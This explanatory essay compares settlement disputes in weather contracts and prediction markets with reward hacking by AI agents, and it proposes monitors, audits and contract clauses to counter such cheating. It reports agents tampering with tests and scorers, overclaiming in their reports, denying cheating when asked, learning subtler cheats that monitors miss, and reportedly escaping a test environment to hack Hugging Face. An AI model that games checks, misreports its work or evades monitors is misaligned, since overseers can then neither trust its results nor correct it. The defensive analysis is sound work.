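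An agent has no honest way to pass an impossible task, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it would cheat in ordinary work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, uses ordinary tasks and newer models. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The table combines figures from the tracker, Faisal, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

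| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In 2025, Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more. The position of leading models at the top of this table suggests that the pattern has changed, although the two sets of tasks are very different. A low average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check the verdicts.

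Users report the same behaviour in everyday work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 217 as reward hacking, 87 as faked metrics and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified these reports or knows how many successful runs to compare them with, so they show only that users encounter the problem outside the laboratory.

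Models that learn to cheat in training may also misbehave in other ways. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. Anthropic found something similar in 2025, using programming tasks from its own production training.

### Keeping the agent away from the tests

Zhong and colleagues tried two ways to protect tests from agents, much as a fence protects a weather sensor from people. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing but also lowered scores on the unaltered benchmark, presumably because agents use the tests to find their own mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but did not stop agents from recognising a test and treating it as a special case. A principal can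 combine the two methods by giving the agent some tests to work with and grading it on others.

Isolation fails if the agent can break out. According to InternetUA, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues doubted that isolating or encrypting the reward process would keep working as agents became more capable. This is less of a problem for weather stations, because the people who might tamper with them are not rapidly becoming more skilled.

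### Cross-checks

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether a language model could recognise cheating from a record of the agent's work. Their monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On the more complicated SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one missed case, the monitor accepted the agent's justification that the wrong behaviour was for compatibility with older software.

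The monitor's evidence in that case included the agent's own explanation, so it was not independent in the sense the theorem requires. Asking the agent directly is no better. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A useful cross-check therefore uses evidence the agent did not write, such as the results of running its program on new inputs.

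### Caps on the score

Capping the score removes the gain from an implausibly good result, such as a program that appears to run in no time. A cap has no effect on a pass/fail task, because a false pass and a genuine one both score 1.

The 2017 paper proposes a related method called quantilisation. The agent picks at random from all the options whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of choosing the one with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, the agent's average loss is at most about 6% of the maximum reward.

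In one experiment on a small grid, a false tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, while four other tiles were truly worth 0.9 each. A standard learning agent settled on the false tile and earned about 0.01 per step. Quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, although individual runs varied widely. When the grid had only one good tile, the best quantilising agent averaged 0.38. The method depends on good options being much more common than false ones. On a very hard task, where most passes may be false, choosing at random among them would not help much.

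### Penalties and a way to stop

A developer can threaten an agent in the prompt or subtract from its reward in training, but cannot fine or imprison it. A participant in a one-week BlueDot project reproduced METR's finding that o3 cheats on an AI research task. The model cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions did not help, but after the participant added a line saying that cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in three of ten runs.

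Wording had an even larger effect in one of the ImpossibleBench experiments. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when instructed to pass all the tests, but 1% of the time when instructed to stop and explain any faulty test. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, however, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time under strict instructions, compared with 66% under looser ones.

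Zhong and colleagues reduced cheating further by letting agents end a task and flag it for a person to look at. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Scores on the unaltered tasks fell slightly.

An outcome criterion can give partial credit for a report that a task is impossible, but the credit should depend on whether the report is correct. If every such report earned 0.3 and a solution earned 1, an agent with a 20% chance of solving the task would score higher on average by giving up.

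Rejecting one agent's cheating may not deter others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

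Vaid concludes that catching a cheat is not enough once other agents have seen it. A principal who runs a team of agents should therefore remove rejected work from the agents' shared files and keep a copy that only auditors can read.

### Training against a detector

The condition for profitable tampering suggests making detection more likely or the penalty larger. In training, this can have an unwanted effect. Suppose a pass earns 1, but a cheat that the monitor catches costs 1. The monitor catches 90% of crude cheats and 20% of subtle ones, and both kinds always pass the tests. Their average rewards are:

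crude: 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8

subtle: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

Training makes crude cheating rarer, but on tasks that the agent can solve honestly less than 60% of the time, training favours subtle cheating over honest work. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, and the developer may conclude that the agent has stopped cheating.

METR warns against training of this kind. It cites 2025 research at OpenAI by Baker and colleagues, which found that models trained not to exploit a task sometimes cheated in cleverer ways that were harder for the monitor to detect. METR would like to see more experiments on this. It says that in the worst case, a model could learn to leave all evidence of bad intentions out of its written reasoning.

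That would destroy a valuable source of evidence. In a pilot project, OpenAI ran METR's classifier on o3's reasoning from 2,752 past queries, and METR's staff confirmed that the cases the classifier rated most suspicious contained reasoning about cheating. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which models could use clues to reach an answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the reasoning.

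METR's alternative to punishing the model is to use the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring program, then repair it. A repair removes the gain in every run, including runs where the monitor would have missed the cheating. Repairing takes more work than punishing and doesn't fix undiscovered flaws. But leaving a known flaw in place is worse, because training will keep rewarding behavior that exploits it.

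### Detectors outside the reward

A developer can also keep some monitors out of the reward to check whether the agent is cheating less or has only learned to avoid detection. Suppose monitor A contributes to the reward and monitor B, which uses different evidence, does not. Before training, each flags 20% of runs. After training, A flags only 2%. If B has also fallen to about 2%, the agent probably cheats less. If B still flags 15%, the agent has probably learned to avoid being flagged by A.

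Monitor B could use planted flaws. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds flaws to the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench so that software can detect when an agent exploits one. The same tasks can be used to test whether a prompt that warns about some exploits also prevents others it does not mention. No person or model has to interpret the agent's behaviour, but the method measures only whether the agent exploits the planted flaws. An agent that recognises a planted flaw might avoid it and exploit a real one.

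Monitor B can become less reliable even if it is left out of the reward formula. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that B flags least, this selection favours versions that evade B as well as versions that cheat less. The pressure is much weaker than that from thousands of rounds of training, but it grows with the number of versions. An outside auditor could keep another detector and apply it only after the developer has chosen a version to release. If the developer then uses the results to retrain the model, the auditor will need a new detector for the next version.

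## Who decides a disputed outcome

Even with agreed sources, fallbacks and cut-offs, the parties may disagree about what a term means or whether to trust a reading. Depending on the contract, one of the parties, an independent firm, an exchange or a court then decides.

### From the calculation agent to the court

In a private contract, the bank on one side of the trade is often the calculation agent. This is cheap, and the other side can usually repeat the calculation from published data. The conflict of interest matters more when the calculation involves judgement. GlobalCapital notes that some parties let the calculation agent choose the substitute when data stay missing. If two reasonable substitutes, both nearby stations, differ by 2 HDD and the contract pays $5,000 per HDD, the bank has $10,000 at stake in the choice.

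An independent settlement agent has no stake in the outcome. Xweather, which sells this service, supplies certified data to both sides. The company says that one party may know more than the other about a station or how its data are processed, and that a neutral supplier reduces this advantage. But a certificate confirms only what the weather was at a given station. If a contract covers "rainfall in Chicago" without naming a station, a certified total for O'Hare airport does not show that O'Hare is the right station to use.

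The parties can also negotiate a settlement to avoid the cost of a lawsuit. Suppose $100,000 is in dispute, each side thinks it has an even chance of winning, and a trial would cost each of them $40,000. On average, the buyer would expect to gain $10,000 from a trial and the seller to lose $90,000. Both would therefore prefer any settlement between $10,000 and $90,000, and the amount they agree on may depend more on which side can wait longer than on the weather.

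Court cases can take years. Lyon reports in *Bank of America settles for $17.85m in weather derivatives lawsuit* that Diamond State Insurance agreed to pay the bank $17.85 million to settle claims under weather derivatives policies written through a now-defunct agency. The bank had sought its money for four years, and the case had been before a federal court in New York since 2000. Because the parties settled, other traders had no final judgment on the policies to rely on.

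### Kalshi's two powers

Kalshi decides outcomes itself. Its New York temperature contract refers to two powers that the January 2025 edition of Kalshi's rulebook describes in detail.

Under Rule 7.1, Kalshi may "at its sole discretion" open a review before it pays. An Outcome Review Committee then has 24 hours to examine the evidence and determine the outcome. The committee has "full discretion", and its determinations "are final".

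This power protects traders from a payment based on a false reading. If someone heated the Central Park thermometer, the committee could reject the result. But under Rule 7.1, traders get no hearing, no right to see the evidence and no appeal. By contrast, a trader whom Kalshi accuses of breaking its rules has 15 days to respond, can inspect most of the evidence, can question witnesses before a panel with no direct interest in the case, and can appeal. A trader can also lose a lot of money in an outcome review, since Kalshi lets each member hold a position of up to $25,000 in the New York contract.

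A full hearing for every review would be too slow. A disciplinary case can take 40 business days from the trader's response to the panel's findings, and everyone holding the contract would have to wait. Kalshi could instead accept written evidence for a few hours and publish the committee's reasons.

The other power is in Rule 7.2. If something may materially affect the source's reliability or transparency, Kalshi "retains the authority to designate a new Source Agency and Underlying", even after trading has begun. The replacement must be objective and verifiable.

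Unless someone can choose a replacement station, a contract might have no temperature source if the Central Park station closes. But the temperature at a replacement such as La Guardia, though also objective and verifiable, can differ from Central Park's by enough to turn a winning contract into a losing one. Naming the replacement in advance, as ISDA's fallbacks allow, would remove most of this risk.

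Regulators can overrule an exchange, as the CFTC did in a 2026 dispute that was not about an outcome review. In July, Kalshi adopted an emergency rule that would have forcibly liquidated some contracts traders already held. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended the rule and directed Kalshi to fulfil open trades involving Michigan residents.

### A storm bond and a late report

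Mariah Re raised $100 million from investors to cover American Family, a US insurer, against severe storms. Property Claim Services (PCS), an agency that estimates the insurance industry's losses from each storm, supplied the data in bulletins. AIR Worldwide, which later did the same job for Jamaica's bond, used those bulletins to calculate the payment.

According to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service, PCS issued a bulletin in April 2011 with loss estimates for each state affected by a storm. On 3 November, it inserted two pages listing locations in Kansas but did not change its estimate of $710 million for the state. AIR used the longer version in its report of 23 November and classified some Kansas losses as "metro", which carried a higher payout factor. This led to a payment of the full $100 million.

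Mariah's liquidators sued all three companies. The contract required AIR to use the latest bulletins available five business days before the reporting date, and the two sides disagreed about whether the November version counted.

Mariah argued that PCS had broken a promise to follow its "current business practices", because it added data after its final estimate and did not email subscribers. In Mariah's view, AIR should have ignored the revised bulletin. The defendants replied that the contract gave PCS broad discretion over its bulletins. They also argued that posting the pages on PCS's website was enough notice and that AIR had to use the latest version.

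In *Mariah Re Ltd. v. American Family Mut. Ins. Co* (2014), the federal district court in New York dismissed every claim. It held that the revised document met the contract's definition of a bulletin. The revision didn't break the contract's "Final Development Date" restriction because it left the industry loss amount unchanged. The court also rejected Mariah's argument that the defendants breached an implied duty of good faith, because such a duty could not override the defendants' express rights under the contracts. The appeal court agreed in *Mariah Re Ltd. Ex Rel. Varga v. American Family Mutual Insurance* (2015), four years after the storm.

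The court dismissed the case before trial, at a stage when a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would be a breach. It therefore never decided why PCS added the pages or whether the Kansas losses belonged in the "metro" category.

The payout depended on the size and location of the losses, but the cut-off did not prevent a late change to the locations. A finality cut-off should cover every input to the formula. Similarly, if a developer fixes the version of a test but lets someone rewrite the judge's instructions, part of the agent's criterion can still change.

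### A token vote on a bitcoin sale

If a proposed outcome on Polymarket is challenged twice, holders of its dispute token, UMA, vote on the result. Those with more tokens get more votes. In 2026, token holders decided whether Strategy, a company that owns a large amount of bitcoin, had sold any by 31 May.

Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), traders who had bet "yes" argued that the sale took place before the deadline, while the other side argued that nobody had confirmed it by then. On 1 June, Polymarket stated in a note on the market that later confirmation did not count. About 98.6% of the voting power then went to "no".

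Token holders often have a stake in the results they decide. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had money at stake. The ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets.

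Buying votes could also be profitable. During a 2025 dispute over whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, all UMA tokens together were worth $95 million, while trading in the disputed market had reached $242 million, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Trading volume counts the same contract each time it changes hands, so the winnings at stake were probably much smaller. But an attacker would need only a majority of the tokens that vote, and could sell them afterwards.

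None of this shows that self-interest decided the Strategy vote. One trader, who claimed to have lost $500,000, told other users that the voters had to follow Polymarket's rules, including the new note. If that is right, Polymarket effectively decided the outcome when it wrote the note, even though it cannot override a vote. Two investors have since sued Polymarket over the result, according to Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026).

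Better wording would probably have prevented the dispute. The question gave one deadline and did not make clear whether it applied to the sale or to the evidence. Kalshi's New York contract has separate dates for the two, so the temperature must occur on the named day but the report can come out later. Polymarket could have asked whether Strategy would sell bitcoin by 31 May, according to any company filing published by 15 June.

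### Fixed rules or discretion

Traders can price a contract more accurately if they know exactly what will decide it. A rule fixed before trading starts cannot favour whoever later holds the largest position, and applying it takes little time or trust. Galaxy Research, a cryptocurrency research firm quoted by The Block, wanted Polymarket to lock its criteria when it lists a market and settle verifiable events automatically. Hyperliquid, a rival platform, already has a similar system, in which computers check a source named in advance and settle each contract at 1 or 0 without a vote.

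However, a rule that pays on whatever the sensor reports will also pay on a reading that everyone knows is false. Automation also doesn't help when the criterion is vague. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that a $345 million Polymarket contract on peace with Iran ran into a dispute over whether an interim agreement met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace.

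A person with discretion can use evidence that nobody thought to list in the contract, such as a sudden drop in humidity beside a thermometer. This lets them correct mistakes, but they can also make new ones, and traders have to predict their decisions as well as the weather.

Suppose two readings in 1,000 are wrong. A reviewer who examines every reading corrects both but also changes 1% of the accurate ones by mistake, creating about ten new errors. Now suppose the reviewer may act only on readings that fail a written check. As in the earlier screening example, the check catches both errors and flags 1.2% of the accurate readings. The reviewer then sees about 12 accurate readings and, at the same 1% error rate, has about a 12% chance of changing one of them.

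In this example, discretion improves the results only when a rule limits its use. The check would still miss a small, careful manipulation, so an exchange might also open a review when a trader presents specific evidence of tampering.

An exchange can also turn its past decisions into rules. In March 2026, after a backlash over a market on Iran, Kalshi filed an amendment for contracts whose main subject dies. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that the amendment authorises settlement at the last price before the death, but lets the review committee set a fair value if needed. Kalshi said it was writing down its existing practice. Traders can at least read how such contracts usually settle before they buy.

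### Agents and incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that rewards for AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts. Their argument has four steps:

1. A complete contract would give a worker the right reward for every action in every situation, but nobody can write one. People cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some facts. An order for 100 pounds of peas may not say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.
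2. AI designers face similar limits, so they should expect rewards to be wrong in some situations, even when the engineering is good.
3. Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. A worker paid for each box carried across a room will walk around a vase, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot with the same reward will knock it over.
4. To be aligned with people, an AI system must therefore predict which actions a community would consider wrong, and treat them as costly.

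A designer cannot simply program in a rule about vases, because breaking one might be acceptable if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment and much worse if the vase is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want the system to learn how a community judges such cases.

They also argue that the comparison holds even though a worker has interests of their own, while a designer chooses an AI system's goal. If the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, a conflict arises because the system can increase its reward at the designer's expense.

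*Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) adopts the comparison and treats an incomplete contract as the counterpart of a misspecified reward. Later evidence suggests that predicting people's judgements is easier than making an agent act on them. In METR's tests, o3 often identified cheating as wrong but did it anyway. A worker who breaks a vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Developers have to build an equivalent deterrent into an agent, and training can teach the agent to ignore that deterrent if the reward comes only from tests.

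Courts may use implied terms to fill gaps in a contract, but in Mariah Re the New York court would not use one to take away a right that the contract expressly gave. Similarly, a principal who tells an agent that only the test result matters may find it hard to rely on an unstated rule against exploiting the tests.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties sometimes leave a gap in a contract on purpose and expect a third party with better information to fill it later. They list this as a possible approach for AI rewards, but leave open whether AI systems will need their own legal institutions to resolve ambiguity. Someone would have to dispute an agent's grade before a third party could rule on it.

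### A grade with no challenger

In a weather contract, an error that helps one side costs the other side money, so the losing side has a reason to find it. An agent in training has no counterparty looking for errors. If the verifier passes the agent's bad work, the agent gets a higher reward and the principal may never notice. If it rejects good work, the agent normally has no way to complain. The missing grades on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard were discovered because an outside researcher chose to look.

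A company whose agent scores badly on a benchmark has a reason to look for correct answers that the verifier rejected, but little reason to report wrong answers that passed. In the earlier example, an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks. The verifier rejects six of those successes and passes two of the 40 failures, giving a score of 56, which is four points too low. If the company successfully appeals all six rejections and nobody questions the two false passes, the score rises to 62, which is two points too high.

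Appeals against failures make a benchmark's results more accurate, but the remaining errors tend to favour the agent. Comparisons between agents also become less reliable, because a large company can afford more appeals than a small one. The benchmark's owner could reduce this bias by reviewing a random sample of passes whenever it hears appeals against failures.

### Human audits

An audit can find false passes without waiting for a complaint. If 10% of an agent's passes are false, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, so an audit of this size will often miss a rare fault.

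Audits can also affect payment. Suppose a supplier charges $10 for each task its agent passes, and the client audits 5% of passes. If the client withholds the fee only for the false passes it finds, the supplier still gets paid for about 95% of them. To remove the gain, the client would also have to charge a $190 penalty for each one it finds (0.95 × $10 ÷ 0.05), which is harsh if the mistake was honest. The client can instead reduce the whole bill by the share of audited passes that were false, paying 4% less if 4% of the sample fails. This removes the supplier's average gain from false passes without a penalty, although the reduction will vary widely by chance when the sample is small.

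Human reviewers make mistakes too. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. A second reviewer can check a contested verdict, preferably without knowing the first verdict or which agent did the work. Speedwell similarly asks not to know the strike of a weather contract.

### Paying for a challenge

A principal can also pay a person or another agent to challenge passes. To discourage careless challenges, the principal could require a deposit that the challenger loses if the challenge fails. With a $30 reward and a $10 deposit, a challenge is worth making only if it has more than a 25% chance of succeeding. A larger deposit would deter more weak challenges, but also more good ones in uncertain cases.

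The challenger should have to provide evidence that someone else can check. For a program, this might be an input that produces the wrong answer. The person deciding the dispute can then run the program instead of judging which side argues better. The method works less well for a legal memo or a design, where a flaw may be a matter of opinion.

The principal also has to keep the challenger independent. If the agent's developer supplies the challenger and earns more when the agent passes, the developer has the same conflict of interest as a token holder who votes on their own bet.

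### AI judges

An AI judge can read every case at low cost, but its mistakes matter more if its decision is final. On the set of maths problems described earlier, an AI judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. The table applies those rates to the agent that solves 60 of 100 tasks. It assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the tests' mistakes and that the human reviewer is always right.

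| Who decides | Score | Wrong verdicts | Cases a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 56 | 8 | 0 |
| AI judge alone | 64 | 23 | 0 |
| Tests, with every rejection appealed to the AI judge | 74 | 16 | 0 |
| A person, when the tests and the AI judge disagree | 60 | 2 | 28 |

Appeals to the AI judge do harm here because the tests rejected 38 real failures and only six successes. On appeal, the judge restores five of the successes but also passes about 13 of the failures. The judge is much more useful for choosing which cases a person should read. It disagrees with the tests on 28 cases, which include about six of the eight wrong verdicts.

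Real results would probably be worse, because an AI judge and a set of tests can miss the same fault. Adding more AI judges may not help much, since leading models tend to make the same mistakes. People also find problems that AI reviewers miss, as engineers did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

An AI judge's reliability also depends on the task and the agent. The monitors in the ImpossibleBench experiments missed far more cheating on SWE-bench tasks than on programming puzzles, and strong models fooled the verifier without an answer key much more easily than weak ones did. If the judge in the table passed 83% of wrong answers, as that verifier did with strong models, a person would have to read 46 cases instead of 28 but would find fewer of the wrong verdicts. A principal who switches to a stronger agent should therefore remeasure the judge's error rates on that agent's work.

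## A complete criterion for one agent task

In this invented example, an online shop hires a supplier whose AI agent will run the shop's support desk for June. The agent will handle 2,000 tickets, each the record of one customer's request. The shop wants it to "resolve customers' problems" and offers the supplier a basic fee plus a $10,000 bonus. In the first draft of the contract, the supplier earns the bonus if the agent closes 85% of the tickets. The agent could meet this target by closing 1,700 tickets without reading them.

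### Why "closed" is a poor measure

Ticket statuses are unreliable even when nobody has a reason to fake them. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,211 support threads at an American supercomputing centre. Of the threads that staff had marked complete, 18% were unresolved, and another 319 threads were resolved but never marked complete. At the same rate, the shop's 1,700 closed tickets would include 306 unsolved problems.

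The word also means different things to different people. *The Accuracy and Validity of 311 Data Could Be Improved* (City of Kansas City, Missouri, 2015) examined the city's system for reporting problems such as potholes and broken streetlights. Some departments closed a case when they created a work order, and others only after an inspector had confirmed the repair. *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (City of Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2026) shows a pothole request marked "completed" although the crew had not filled the hole because of road construction.

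Companies that sell support agents use somewhat better definitions. Fin, Intercom's support agent, costs $0.99 for each conversation it resolves. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or doesn't reply within 24 hours. So if a frustrated customer leaves, the conversation still counts as resolved unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. For Zendesk's standard messaging agents, *About automated resolutions for AI agents* requires 72 hours of inactivity and a check by a language model.

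Customer satisfaction alone would not be a safe measure either, because customers would presumably give excellent ratings to agents that paid them money they were not owed. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested support agents on 668 simulated tickets. When ineligible customers politely asked for an exception, roughly nine in ten agents made payments the company did not owe, even when the agents had the relevant rule.

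### The ten clauses

| Clause | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outcome | A ticket is resolved if the customer received what the shop's policy of 1 June required within seven days of asking, and the agent did nothing the policy forbids. A transfer to staff counts only if the policy calls for one. | The agent gains nothing by closing an unsolved ticket or giving away refunds. |
| 2. Source | The evidence is the shop's order and payment records and a message log that the agent cannot edit. Ticket statuses, surveys and the agent's own reports do not count. | The agent has to write to the ticket system to do its job, so that system is poor evidence of how well it did. |
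| 3. Time window | The contract covers every ticket opened from 00:00 on 1 June to 23:59 on 30 June, local time. A reopened ticket keeps its original date. | The agent cannot drop hard tickets or restart the clock. |
| 4. Reopening | If the customer reports the same problem within 14 days of closure, through any channel, the ticket is unresolved unless the original answer was correct. | Some fixes fail only after a few days. |
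| 5. Audit | On 22 July an independent auditor draws 200 tickets at random, checks each against the evidence and reports by 31 July. The supplier earns $10,000 if at least 170 are resolved. | The agent cannot tell in June which tickets the auditor will check. |
| 6. Fallback | If the log is missing, the auditor uses the payment processor's and email provider's records, and if those are insufficient, draws another ticket. If the agent caused the loss, the ticket is unresolved. | An accident does not hurt the supplier, and destroying evidence does not help it. |
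| 7. Finality | Either side may challenge the result until 7 August. It becomes final on 14 August unless a tampering inquiry is open. | Both companies can close their books. |
| 8. Tampering | Payment waits while the reviewer examines evidence that someone altered the records, sample or rules. The supplier forfeits the fee if it or its agent did so, and the shop owes the full fee if it was responsible. | Delaying a payment is easier than recovering one. |
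| 9. Cap | The performance fee cannot exceed $10,000. | The cap limits the cost of any fault that nobody has noticed. |
| 10. Reviewer | A named person, paid equally by both sides, decides challenges in writing within five business days, and may interpret the clauses but not change them. | Someone without a stake has to settle disputes before the cut-off. |

The clauses cover the items that a weather contract specifies, with the shop's policy as the main definition of success. That policy will have gaps. In one test, Devanathan and colleagues deleted the rule naming the team responsible for one kind of request, so the correct response was to leave the field blank or ask a person. Agents from six of the seven systems failed every such ticket, sending the requests to a team named only in a retired note. Clause 1 therefore works only if the policy requires the agent to refer any case the policy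 does not cover to a person.

An agent may also find a better solution than those the policy provides for. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's rules. The model failed the test as written but served the customer better. Under clause 10, the reviewer could not reward such a solution if the policy forbade it. The shop would have to change the policy for July.

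### What the auditor should look at

Clause 2 excludes the agent's own account of its work because such accounts are often misleading. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents built on 12 models by having them review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not open every file, and in 80.4% of those runs its final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. If the shop uses an AI auditor, it should check the access log to confirm that the auditor opened all 200 tickets.

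Reading the conversation is not enough either. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that agents in simulated customer service told the customer the job was done in 45% of failed airline conversations and 47% of failed retail ones. Advani then gave language models the transcripts and asked whether the agent had succeeded. Given one false claim of success and one real success, the best judge would rate the false one as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. An auditor who looks for the refund in the payment records avoids this problem.

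The auditor's independence also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. The trial covered 473 plants, according to 3ie, which funds and reviews such evaluations. For 233 of these plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent agencies recheck some of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, according to a policy summary with the same title.

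Both sides of the support contract have a stake in the score, so they could agree on a list of auditors, draw one at random and split the auditor's fixed fee.

### How far a sample of 200 can be trusted

Suppose the agent truly resolves 1,740 of the 2,000 tickets, or 87%. The supplier deserves the fee, but a random sample may contain too many of the 260 failures. On average, 174 of the 200 sampled tickets are resolved, with a standard deviation of:

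√(200 × 0.87 × 0.13 × 1,800 ÷ 1,999) ≈ 4.5 tickets

The last factor, 1,800 ÷ 1,999, allows for the auditor drawing a tenth of a finite list. Teaching notes from the University of Rhode Island use the hypergeometric distribution for this kind of sampling. That distribution gives a 16% chance that 169 or fewer of the sampled tickets are resolved, so the supplier would wrongly lose the fee about one month in six. A common shortcut, which ignores the finite list and the fact that tickets come in whole numbers, gives a chance of one in five.

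The audit can also err in the shop's disfavour. An agent that truly resolves only 83% of tickets has a 25% chance of passing.

A pass mark alone doesn't determine who should bear these errors. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the body that accredits British laboratories, explains that a simple acceptance limit cannot be a valid decision rule on its own. One remedy is a guard band, a margin between the required value and the value at which the tester accepts a result. ISO/IEC (2012) describes acceptance limits that balance the producer's risk of having good items rejected against the consumer's risk of accepting bad ones. In this contract, the supplier bears the producer's risk and the shop bears the consumer's.

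| Rule | Fee wrongly lost at a true 87% | Fee wrongly paid at a true 83% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tickets, pass at 85% | 16% | 25% |
| 400 tickets, pass at 85% | 8% | 13% |
| 800 tickets, pass at 85% | 1% | 3% |
| 200 tickets, pass at 82% | 1% | 69% |
| 200 tickets, pass at 88% | 62% | 3% |

A margin mostly shifts the risk from one party to the other, while a larger sample lowers it for both. If each ticket takes 15 minutes to check at $40 an hour, the 200-ticket audit costs $2,000, and doubling the sample adds another $2,000. At a true rate of 87%, the extra checks would spare the supplier an undeserved $10,000 loss in about 8% of months, an average saving of $800 a month.

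A graded payment costs nothing extra. Suppose the supplier earns $500 for each percentage point above 75%, up to $10,000 at 95%. At a true rate of 87%, it earns $6,000 on average, and sampling error typically shifts the fee by about $1,100. One wrong verdict changes the fee by $250. With the pass mark, one verdict can change it by $10,000, so both sides would dispute every ticket when the score is near the threshold.

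The shop would then pay $2,500 for a score of 80%, which it might consider poor service. If 85% matters in itself, perhaps because the shop has promised it to someone else, a pass mark with a larger sample is better. Otherwise the graded schedule should replace the pass mark in clause 5, as the rest of the example assumes.

None of these options corrects the auditor's own mistakes. If the auditor rejects 5% of resolved tickets and accepts 2% of unresolved ones, an agent that actually resolves 87% of tickets will score 83% on average. With a pass mark of 85%, a larger sample would make this agent more likely to fail. A second person could recheck 50 of the tickets to roughly estimate these error rates.

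### Five events

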